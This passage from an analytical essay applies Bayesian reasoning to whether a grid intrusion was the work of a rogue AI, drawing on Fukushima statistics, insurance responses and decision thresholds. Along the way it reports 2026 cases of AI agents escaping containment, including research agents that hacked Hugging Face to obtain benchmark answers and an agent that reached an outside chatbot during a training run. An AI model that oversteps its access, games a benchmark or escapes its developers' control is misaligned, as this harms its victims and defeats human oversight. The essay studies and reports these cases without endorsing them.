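The agents in the Hugging Face case also had an owner who could stop them, which supports the containment view. Activity on their message board fell sharply as their runs ended, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. A self-sustaining rogue AI might have a developer whom a court could hold responsible, but that developer could no longer switch it off.

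## How far should a first confirmed case move the prior?

The grid analyst gave rogue AI a prior of 0.1%, partly because investigators had traced none of 100 past intrusions to it. Suppose they now trace the 101st to a rogue AI, on evidence so strong that nobody doubts it. She needs a new prior for the 102nd.

If her prior has only one layer, the calculation is short. A real case adds 1 to the a imaginary cases in a Beta(a, b) prior, and 1 to the total:

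before the case: a / (a + b + n)
after the case: (a + 1) / (a + b + n + 1)

When the record is long, the extra 1 in the denominator hardly matters. The first case therefore multiplies the estimate by about:

(a + 1) / a

Laplace's rule has a = 1, so a first confirmed case after 100 clean incidents roughly doubles the estimate, from about 1% to 1.9%. Jeffreys' prior has a = 0.5, so the estimate roughly triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Both factors would be much the same after 10,000 clean incidents.

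A small a makes the jump much larger. The prior that Winkler and colleagues fitted for a new contrast agent has an a of 0.042, so a single serious reaction would multiply the estimated risk by about 25. A doctor who finds that excessive should have chosen a larger a. The grid analyst can use the same check before any case occurs. If she thinks a first case should multiply her estimate by five, her a is 0.25, and if it should only double her estimate, her a is 1.

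### When the case also proves that the culprit exists

Her two-layer prior multiplies the chance that rogue AI actors are at large, which we can call E, by the share of intrusions they would cause. A certain case raises E to 100% as well as raising the share, so the whole prior is multiplied by about:

(1 / E) × (a + 1) / a

Before the case, E was 20% and the share was 0.5%, with a = 1. Now E is 100% and the share is 2/201, or about 1%. Her prior has risen from 0.1% to about 1%, because E rose fivefold and the share roughly doubled.

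Suppose a colleague agreed with her about the share but put E at only 1%. His prior was 0.005%, a twentieth of hers, and the case multiplies it by about 200, bringing him to the same 1% as her. They now agree because the case settled E, the only thing they disagreed about. His estimate rose more than hers because he started out more sceptical, not because he now considers rogue AI more dangerous than she does.

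A longer clean record makes the jump proportionally larger but leaves her with a lower probability. If the first case had come after 1,000 incidents instead of 100, her prior would have gone from 0.004% to about 0.18%. Later cases raise it much less. A second case straight after the first would raise her prior only from 1% to 1.5%, because she already knew such actors exist.

She can revise her estimate tenfold without admitting that the old figure was wrong. She gave the 101st intrusion a 0.1% chance of being a rogue AI's work and a 99.9% chance of having some other cause. She knew beforehand that the first outcome would raise her estimate to 1% and the second would lower it to 0.099%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the 0.1% she started with. Anyone whose estimate falls a little with each incident that has another cause has to accept a big rise when a rogue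 AI case is confirmed.

With the prior now at 1%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 to be 95% sure that a rogue AI was responsible for the next incident, down from about 19,000. The intruder's search for a worthless file raised the probability of a rogue AI to 44% on her original figures, and would raise it to nearly 90% with the new prior.

### What Fukushima did to the estimates

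Nuclear engineers have had to make this kind of revision with real data. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, compared estimates of the meltdown rate with and without the accident. Their record contained nine earlier partial meltdowns, from 1959 to 1989, and about 14,500 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. They counted Fukushima as a single accident and fitted four models to the same record:

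| Model | One meltdown per so many reactor-years, before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1,620 | 1,500 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from engineering studies | 2,460 | 2,280 | 1.08 |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 103,000 | 31,000 | 3.3 |
| Recent years count for more | 22,600 | 510 | 44 |

The first two results come from almost the same arithmetic as the analyst's. After nine recorded meltdowns, a tenth raises the count by a ninth, or 11%, and another year of operation by the world's reactors reduces the increase in the estimated rate to 8%. The prior in the second model is equivalent to one imaginary meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, so the count goes from 10 to 11. Both models assume that a reactor in 2010 was as likely to melt down as one in 1960, so they average the newest accident with half a century of earlier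 experience, which reduces its effect on the estimate.

The third model lets the rate change by a fixed percentage each year, and the best fit was a fall of about 11%. By 2010 the estimated rate was so low that another meltdown was unexpected, and adding it to the data more than tripled the estimate.

In the fourth model, a Poisson exponentially weighted moving average, older evidence loses about 19% of its weight each year. By 2010, the nine meltdowns before Fukushima together carried only about 0.025 times the weight of a new one. The formula for a first case therefore nearly applies to Fukushima, even though it was the tenth meltdown on the list. With a = 0.025, the formula gives a factor of 41, close to the 44 that the full model produced.

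Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because their data failed a test of whether accidents in one year were independent of those in earlier years. Reactors run for decades and safety lessons spread slowly, so recent years are a better guide to the present fleet. They also defend the size of the jump. Waves of more than 10 metres had been documented in the area by the 1980s, but the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator ignored this evidence, and other plants probably have similar weaknesses.

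The factor of 44 is still hard to accept at face value. The paper's abstract gives a factor of ten, which doesn't match its results. With 433 reactors in operation, the new rate would also mean nearly one meltdown a year, and meltdowns weren't that frequent in the next few years. The choice of model also depends on how an accident is defined. The journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), tries three definitions and finds that independence fails once less serious events are included.

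AI agents change much faster than reactors, so the analyst has good reason to discount old incidents heavily, which gives a first case more weight. But part of the surprise at Fukushima came from models in which accidents were becoming rarer. If she expected agents to become more capable and more widely used, she should have expected a first case sooner or later, and it should move her estimate less.

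### A case from somewhere else

The tenfold jump assumed that the first case was an intrusion into a power grid, but none of the confirmed cases of 2026 was. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get answers to a benchmark, which would not be a reason to attack a power grid.

The attack proves that rogue AI actors exist. The first layer of the analyst's prior requires more than that, because an actor that could break into this grid would have to be at large during this standoff. She might judge that the news raises that chance from 20% to 50%. No grid intrusion has joined her file, so she has no new evidence about the share, which stays at 0.5%:

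50% × 0.5% = 0.25%

Her prior has risen by a factor of two and a half instead of ten. The table shows what each interpretation of the first case would mean for the next incident.

| What the first case changes | Prior for rogue AI | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | 999 | 18,981 |
| Chance they are at large rises to 50% | 0.25% | 399 | 7,581 |
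| Chance they are at large rises to 100% | 0.5% | 199 | 3,781 |
| That chance rises to 100% and the share doubles | 1% | 99 | 1,881 |

The 50% is a judgement, and an analyst could argue for a higher figure. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, a government system, had an ordinary research task, and a grid contractor's maintenance agent might do something similar. The analyst could also count cases from outside the grid towards the share, at a reduced weight. If she treats one as a tenth of a grid case, the share rises from 0.5% to 0.55%, but she can't tell from the record whether a tenth is the right fraction.

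The news should move her much less on self-sustaining rogue AI, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

### If the confirmation is wrong

A first case also counts for less if somebody may have misidentified it. If the analyst is only r sure that the case is real, her new prior is a weighted average:

new prior = r × (prior if the case is real) + (1 − r) × (prior if it is not)

The most favourable example was a grid intrusion that would raise her prior from 0.1% to 1% if she were certain it was genuine. If she is 90% sure, she ends up at 0.91%, so modest doubt makes little difference. But if the only evidence is a single file that a forger could have planted, and she can be at most 9% sure the case is genuine, her prior rises only to about 0.18%.

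An early claim shows how this could go wrong. In early July 2026, before anyone had connected OpenAI with an attack, the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish without human direction. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) describes more than 600 actions, ending in the destruction of a company's database. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and threw it away, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying.

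An extortion attack that makes payment useless could be the work of an AI agent acting on its own, but it could equally be the work of a criminal who launched a careless agent and left it alone. Sysdig's researchers remarked that such an attack now takes little more than the money to run an agent, which suggests that they had a human operator in mind. "No person directing it" may describe only how the attack ran, and is little evidence of whether anyone wanted it. An analyst who counted it as the first rogue case would have raised her prior because of an attack that a person may well have ordered.

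### Eighty cases or one?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are untested and don't mean that there were 80 successful attacks.

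If the analyst added all 80 incidents to her file as cases, her expected share would rise from 1/200 to 81/280, or 29%. That is far too high. Few of the incidents can have resembled a grid intrusion, and she would be adding them without the thousands of intrusions from the same months that had other causes. The 80 are also not independent, since they all come from one developer's models and testing systems. If a single flaw in training or containment lies behind most of them, they should count as closer to one case than to 80.

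Nuclear statisticians have the same difficulty with Fukushima, where one tsunami wrecked three reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events on record, depending on whether those reactors are treated as one event or three.

A forecast can depend heavily on how past events are counted. In June 2011 a French engineer and an economist argued in a newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. As Escobar Rangel and Lévêque explain, the pair took four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, divided by 14,000 reactor-years, and multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years. The result was 1.22, which can't be a probability. Read as an expected number of accidents, it gives about a 71% chance of at least one. Counting Fukushima as one accident instead of three lowers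 that chance to 46%.

Cases from different developers are better evidence of a general tendency than more cases from the same one. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute each reported rogue behaviour in its own tests within about a month of OpenAI's admission. But these cases are not fully independent, because most involved deliberately difficult security tests, and a weakness common to such tests would affect every organisation that runs them.

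A first case can also make later ones rarer. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, point out that accidents change safety standards, which is one reason past frequencies are not reliable estimates of future risk. OpenAI said it strengthened the safeguards on its research systems after the summer. But California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after that work had begun, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. It would be rash to assume that the cause of the July attack has been removed.

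### The rival explanation is growing too

Once investigators prove that an AI agent broke into the grid, the analyst has to compare a rogue AI with one that somebody directed. The first case raises one side of that comparison, and criminals and states are raising the other. The table gives the probability of a rogue AI after such proof:

| Prior for rogue AI | If 10% of intrusions are human-directed AI attacks | If 20% are | If 50% are |
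|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Suppose the Hugging Face case raises her prior for a rogue AI from 0.1% to 0.25%, while attacks by AI agents under human direction double from 10% of intrusions to 20%. If she then has proof that an AI agent carried out an intrusion, the probability that the agent was rogue is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% before these changes.

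Directed attacks are probably growing at roughly that pace, though the evidence is indirect. The insurance broker Aon forecast earlier in 2026 that nearly 20% of cyberattacks would involve generative AI by 2027, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Many attacks that involve generative AI are not run by an agent, so the table's share would be smaller.

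Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second, as IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports. Two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for instance to write malware. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. These are accounts that one company caught and could study in detail, so the shares may not hold for attackers in general.

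Criminals are also building agents that need very little supervision. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and captured the full instructions of an agent that attacked it. Its makers designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and to run on AI models hijacked from other people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. A victim of such an agent would see no sign of a human operator.

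### Old files and new excuses

A higher prior applies to past incidents as well as future ones. Suppose the analyst has an unsolved intrusion on file with evidence that favours a rogue AI by a ratio of 100. With a prior of 0.1%, the probability that a rogue AI was responsible was 9%, and she reasonably put the file away. With a prior of 0.25% the probability is 20%, and with 1% it is 50%, so the file is now worth reopening even though the evidence hasn't changed.

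She should also recheck solved cases in which investigators identified the culprit by elimination. The best candidates are intrusions whose timing and targets an AI developer could check against its own records. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI said in October it was continuing a broader review of its models' activity and had notified affected organisations.

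Reopening old files can lead to circular reasoning. If she raises the probability of each of ten old incidents to 50% because of her new prior, then counts them as five new cases and raises the prior again, she has used the first case twice. An old incident should add to the count only to the extent that its own evidence, such as a match in a developer's logs, supports it.

If the first case was itself a grid intrusion, it also raises the chance that the next culprit will be of yet another new kind. Her file had three kinds of culprit that appeared exactly once, and rogue AI would be a fourth, so the Good–Turing estimate of that chance would rise from 3/100 to 4/101, or about 4%.

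A higher prior also makes forged evidence more persuasive. The planted record that could raise the probability of a rogue AI to at most 9% from a prior of 0.1% could raise it to 20% from a prior of 0.25%, and to 50% from 1%. Forgers therefore have more to gain, and planted records may become more common. If they become ten times as common while the prior rises from 0.1% to 1%, the limit is back at 9%. An analyst who raises her prior for rogue AI but keeps her old estimate of forgery will be too easy to fool.

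Companies may use the same excuse. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner says of the Hugging Face attack that "The AI acted on its own" is technically true and irrelevant to who is responsible. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta likewise rejected talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed OpenAI's internal culture. Their argument is about liability, and it applies even when the excuse is true. The analyst also faces the possibility that the excuse is false, and even a company with no liability at stake might prefer to blame a runaway agent rather than an employee who acted deliberately.

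Insurance also gives victims a motive to blame a rogue AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that cyber policies now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, after bulletins from Lloyd's of London in 2022 and 2024. Exclusions that would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face are still uncommon. If its policy excludes state-sponsored attacks but not rogue AI, the grid operator might be paid for damage only if a rogue AI, rather than the rival state, caused it. Its insurer would have the opposite interest, so the analyst should be wary of attributions from either.

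### Who changed their estimates after July?

There is little evidence that anyone revised an explicit probability. Insurers, security companies and officials have described changes to wording and categories since July, but have given no before-and-after figures for rogue AI. Forecasters and intelligence agencies may have revised their estimates, though agencies seldom publish them.

Insurers had the most direct reason to estimate the risk, and in August several of them, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, told Reuters that they were reviewing their cyber policies. Most were clarifying how existing wording applied to AI, and few were adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber said that the company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Insurers find attacks by autonomous agents hard to price because they have few past claims to go on.

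Some of the apparent reaction to the attack came before it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the body that drafts standard American insurance policy language released its first exclusions for generative AI, which apply to general liability policies, in January 2026. The attack happened six months later.

Insurers seem worried that cases may not be independent. Reuters reports that some are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. A common cause can therefore matter more to an insurer than the average number of cases.

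AI developers also face a shortage of insurance cover. Specialist insurers think the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Underwriters have no claims record to use, so they often rely on simulated tests of how frequently a system makes mistakes, which is a sensible substitute. But low coverage limits may reflect uncertainty or fear of a single enormous loss as much as a higher estimate of how often agents go rogue.

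Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* describes insurers who are beginning to separate AI systems under meaningful human supervision from fully autonomous ones. The analyst can't use these categories to separate attacks that somebody wanted from attacks that nobody did, because they would group OpenAI's escaped agents with a criminal's agent working unattended.

The same is true of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In June Anthropic complained that it didn't yet cover autonomous actions, such as an agent running a whole attack. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that MITRE's new version of 13 October added prompt injection (hiding instructions in what an AI system reads) and the theft of data through AI agents. A state, a criminal or a rogue AI could use either technique.

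Google's threat analysts made the clearest revision, overturning their September assessment because of one case. In November, after finding exploit_agent, they declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", as Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports. But humans directed that attack, so if the grid analyst follows Google's lead, she should raise her estimate for the rival explanation, human direction.

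## What can an analyst report and advise when the prior stays uncertain?

The grid analyst can defend more than one prior for rogue AI. After 100 intrusions with none traced to rogue AI, a two-layer prior gives a probability of 0.1% and Laplace's rule gives about 1%. The confirmed cases of 2026 don't show which is closer to the truth. More research might eventually narrow the gap, but the government has to decide what to do during the standoff.

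### Different culprits, incompatible responses

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began testing how officials would handle a similar problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

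Before they knew this, participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

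Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. So an analyst who reports only that the culprit is unknown can't assume that officials will hold back.

Some steps, which participants called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was to blame. They included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The name is slightly too strong, because isolating a data centre hurts its customers even if nothing was wrong with it. But the benefit of these steps depends much less on who attacked than that of other responses, so officials can consider them without agreeing on a prior for rogue AI.

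The exercises show what people in this position would want to know, but not how well they would judge the probabilities. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and Smith and colleagues report no probability from any participant. Their table lists 50 participants, 33 of them analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 current or former government officials. RAND also designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control, and the second turn presented the culprit's identity as fact. The results therefore don't show whether officials with ambiguous evidence would take a rogue AI too seriously or not seriously enough.

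RAND's European exercises add little on attribution, which was not among the main issues participants discussed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals misused a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, much as the victims in 2026 relied on developers to learn that nobody had ordered the intrusions.

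### Reporting both ends of the range

Suppose the evidence from the grid is 100 times as probable if a rogue AI was responsible as if anyone else was. The analyst can work out the result for each of her two priors. She keeps the rival state's prior at 60% in both cases and takes the extra probability for rogue AI from "something else":

| Prior for rogue AI | Odds before the evidence | Odds after | Rogue AI afterwards | Rival state afterwards |
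|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9% | 55% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 50% | 30% |

The analyst should report both results and explain that they differ because of the priors, since both rows use the same evidence. In the official American vocabulary, a rogue AI is "very unlikely" in the first row and has a "roughly even chance" in the second, so reporting only one row would hide how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

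The odds in the second row are about ten times those in the first, both before and after the evidence. The gap between her two probabilities grew from 0.9 percentage points to about 41 because the same ratio covers more percentage points near the middle of the scale than near zero. The wider range therefore doesn't mean that the evidence made her less certain.

She can also report the prior at which the conclusion would change, and let officials compare it with their own. This uses Bayes' theorem in reverse, as Good did, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) applies the same approach to hypothesis testing. The calculation is:

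break-even prior odds = posterior odds of interest / likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 100 turns prior odds of 1 to 100, the break-even point, into even odds. An official who thinks rogue AI causes fewer than about 1 in 100 such intrusions should therefore still consider it less likely than not that rogue AI caused this one.

Officials don't always find a range helpful. In spring 2011, American analysts and officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their estimates ran from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Obama said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that one can always condense such a range into a single, clearer estimate.

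The analyst can report a single probability instead of a range, but she needs to average her priors before she applies the evidence. If she trusts the 1% and 0.1% priors equally, their average is 0.55%, which gives a posterior of about 36%. Averaging the two posteriors instead gives 30%, which is too low because it keeps the weights equal even though the evidence was almost twice as probable under the 1% prior as under the 0.1% prior. The 36% is easier to use than a range, but it depends on the equal weights, which she chose without much evidence.

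A minister also can't tell from a single probability whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three things that are often conflated in talk of an analyst's confidence: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. These can vary independently. In the grid case, the evidence might be unreliable because it comes from machines the intruder controlled, and reasonable opinions might range from 9% to 50%. If an AI developer will finish searching its logs tomorrow, the estimate could soon move close to 0% or 100%, so the minister has a strong reason to wait. If no more evidence is coming, the minister has no such reason, even though the estimate is 36% in both cases.

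Ranges may also make readers rely less on the narrative that accompanies a forecast. In *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic gave people mock forecasts that combined a narrative of the evidence with a numerical probability. The narrative seemed to influence readers less when it came with a range than with a single figure. This could help with rogue AI, where the narrative is likely to be dramatic, though people reading a mock forecast are under much less pressure than a government in a standoff.

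### When is an explanation probable enough to act on?

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain a rule for this that Pauker and Kassirer developed. Applied to attribution, the rule is to act on an explanation when:

probability > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

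To see why, let p be the probability that the explanation is true. Call the cost of acting on it when it is false H, and the cost of failing to act when it is true B. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and not acting has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is therefore better when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H
p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so the government can apply the rule without putting a price on a war, as long as it can say how much worse one mistake would be than the other. The table uses invented costs in arbitrary units:

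| Action | Explanation it depends on | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly failing to act | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask AI developers to search their logs | Rogue AI | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Disconnect the grid's AI maintenance agents | Rogue AI | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Publicly accuse a developer of losing control of an agent | Rogue AI | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Retaliate against the rival state | Rival state | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

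Suppose the probability of a rogue AI is only 1%. Asking developers to search their logs will probably waste a little of their time, for an expected loss of about 1. Not asking has an expected loss of about 2, because the government might never learn the real cause. The search is therefore justified, but a public accusation is not, because its expected loss is about 79, compared with 0.2 for staying silent. With these losses, even the analyst's initial 60% probability that the rival state was responsible would fall far short of justifying retaliation.

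A check is worth making only if the result could change what the government does. If ministers would strike whatever a log search found, the search would not help. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies this reasoning to medicine and sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A government might reach the upper threshold for isolating a data centre that is almost certainly spreading an attack, but it is hard to imagine reaching it for a retaliatory strike if a log search would take only a day.

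The analyst can also use the thresholds to check whether her uncertainty about the prior affects her advice. After the evidence, her probability for rogue AI is between 9% and 50%. Anywhere in that range, it is high enough to justify the log search but too low to justify the public accusation. Her probability for the rival state is 55% or 30%, depending on the prior, and neither figure justifies retaliation. She can therefore give firm advice on these three decisions without settling on a prior.

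The threshold for disconnecting the maintenance agents, by contrast, is 25%, which lies inside the range. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and dividing those by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives break-even prior odds of 1 to 300. She can therefore tell the government to disconnect the agents if it thinks that rogue AI causes more than about 1 in 300 grid intrusions, or 0.33%. Her earlier estimate of 0.25%, which took account of the Hugging Face case, is slightly below that and gives a posterior of 20%, while her average of 0.55% is above it. She should therefore tell the government that the decision is close.

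Ministers may also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the rule with a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A minister who thinks needlessly disconnecting the agents is twice as bad as the table indicates would have a threshold of 40% instead of 25%.

The original rule also assumes that the probabilities and the harms are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when they aren't, doctors can count the same harm twice. The analyst would make a similar mistake if she raised the probability of a rogue AI because a mistaken strike would be terrible. The government has already counted that harm in its threshold for retaliation.

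### Should she have one prior or several?

Some philosophers think the analyst shouldn't try to settle on a single prior. They represent her belief by a set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise prior. When evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' theorem separately, and the resulting set represents the analyst's updated belief.

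The main argument for this approach is that a probability can be more precise than the evidence justifies. Elga (2010) illustrates this argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, though he goes on to reject it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to say the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste rather than 18% or 91%, and thinking harder or using a faster computer wouldn't help.

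A single probability can also hide how much evidence is behind it. If you have seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, you will probably give heads 50% on the next toss. You might also give heads 50% with a coin you know nothing about. Supporters of imprecise probabilities can represent the first belief as 50% and the second as a wide range.

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference lies in how new evidence changes the two beliefs. The analyst's beta priors already capture this, since one new case moves Beta(1, 199) much further than Beta(10, 1990), although both give an expected share of 0.5%. This seems a good answer about learning, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, a preference that many people have and that supporters of imprecise probabilities consider reasonable.

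A set of priors also represents disagreement well. If one analyst favours 0.1% and another 1%, an agency that reports the average, 0.55%, as its view would give ministers a number that neither analyst believes.

An analyst who uses a set of priors still has to decide where the set begins and ends. If she includes every prior from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence will narrow her range. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. A less extreme set can have nearly the same problem. If its lowest prior is one in a billion, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the bottom of her range only to one in 10 million. She therefore needs a good reason to include a prior that small.

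New information can turn a precise probability into a range too wide to be useful, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the analyst gives exactly 50% to a rogue AI being the culprit, and then an informant whose reliability is completely unknown says that it was. If he is always right, the probability becomes 100%, and if he is always wrong, it becomes 0%. Because her set includes every level of reliability, she ends up with the whole range from 0% to 100%. She would have the same range if he had said the opposite. The philosopher Roger White sees this kind of result as a sign of a problem with imprecise probabilities, since the analyst seems to lose what she knew because of a seemingly worthless report. Supporters reply that she never knew how the report and the culprit were related, and that the range now reflects this.

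Elga objects that people can't work out how to act from imprecise probabilities. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. Your range extends above and below both 40% and 60%, so a permissive rule lets you refuse either bet. But if you refuse both, you give up the $5 you would have gained by taking both, whether or not it rained.

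Elga considers some stricter rules, such as always betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. This prevents you from refusing both bets, but he thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it would be strange for it to support a precise price for every bet.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers found a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele point out that this rule has counterintuitive results in other cases. Even if there were no good decision rules for imprecise probabilities,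 according to the encyclopedia, a range could still be a good description of what somebody believes.

That defence is fair, but the government still has to decide about the maintenance agents. Under a permissive rule, it may either disconnect them or leave them running. A more cautious rule, one of several that Elga discusses, is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Disconnecting the agents has an expected loss of at most 9 units, reached when the probability of a rogue AI is 9%. Leaving them running has an expected loss of up to 15 units, reached when the probability is 50%, so under the cautious rule the government should disconnect them.

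Elga's two bets also have a close equivalent in the grid case. Suppose one precaution costs $2 million and saves $10 million if the culprit is a rogue AI, and another costs $7 million and saves $10 million if it is anyone else. A minister could reject the first because the probability of a rogue AI may be only 9%, and the second because it may be as high as 50%. Each refusal would be defensible on its own, but the two precautions together would have saved a net $1 million whoever was responsible. Ministers can avoid this by agreeing on a single probability, or on a rule for choosing within the range, before they consider either proposal.
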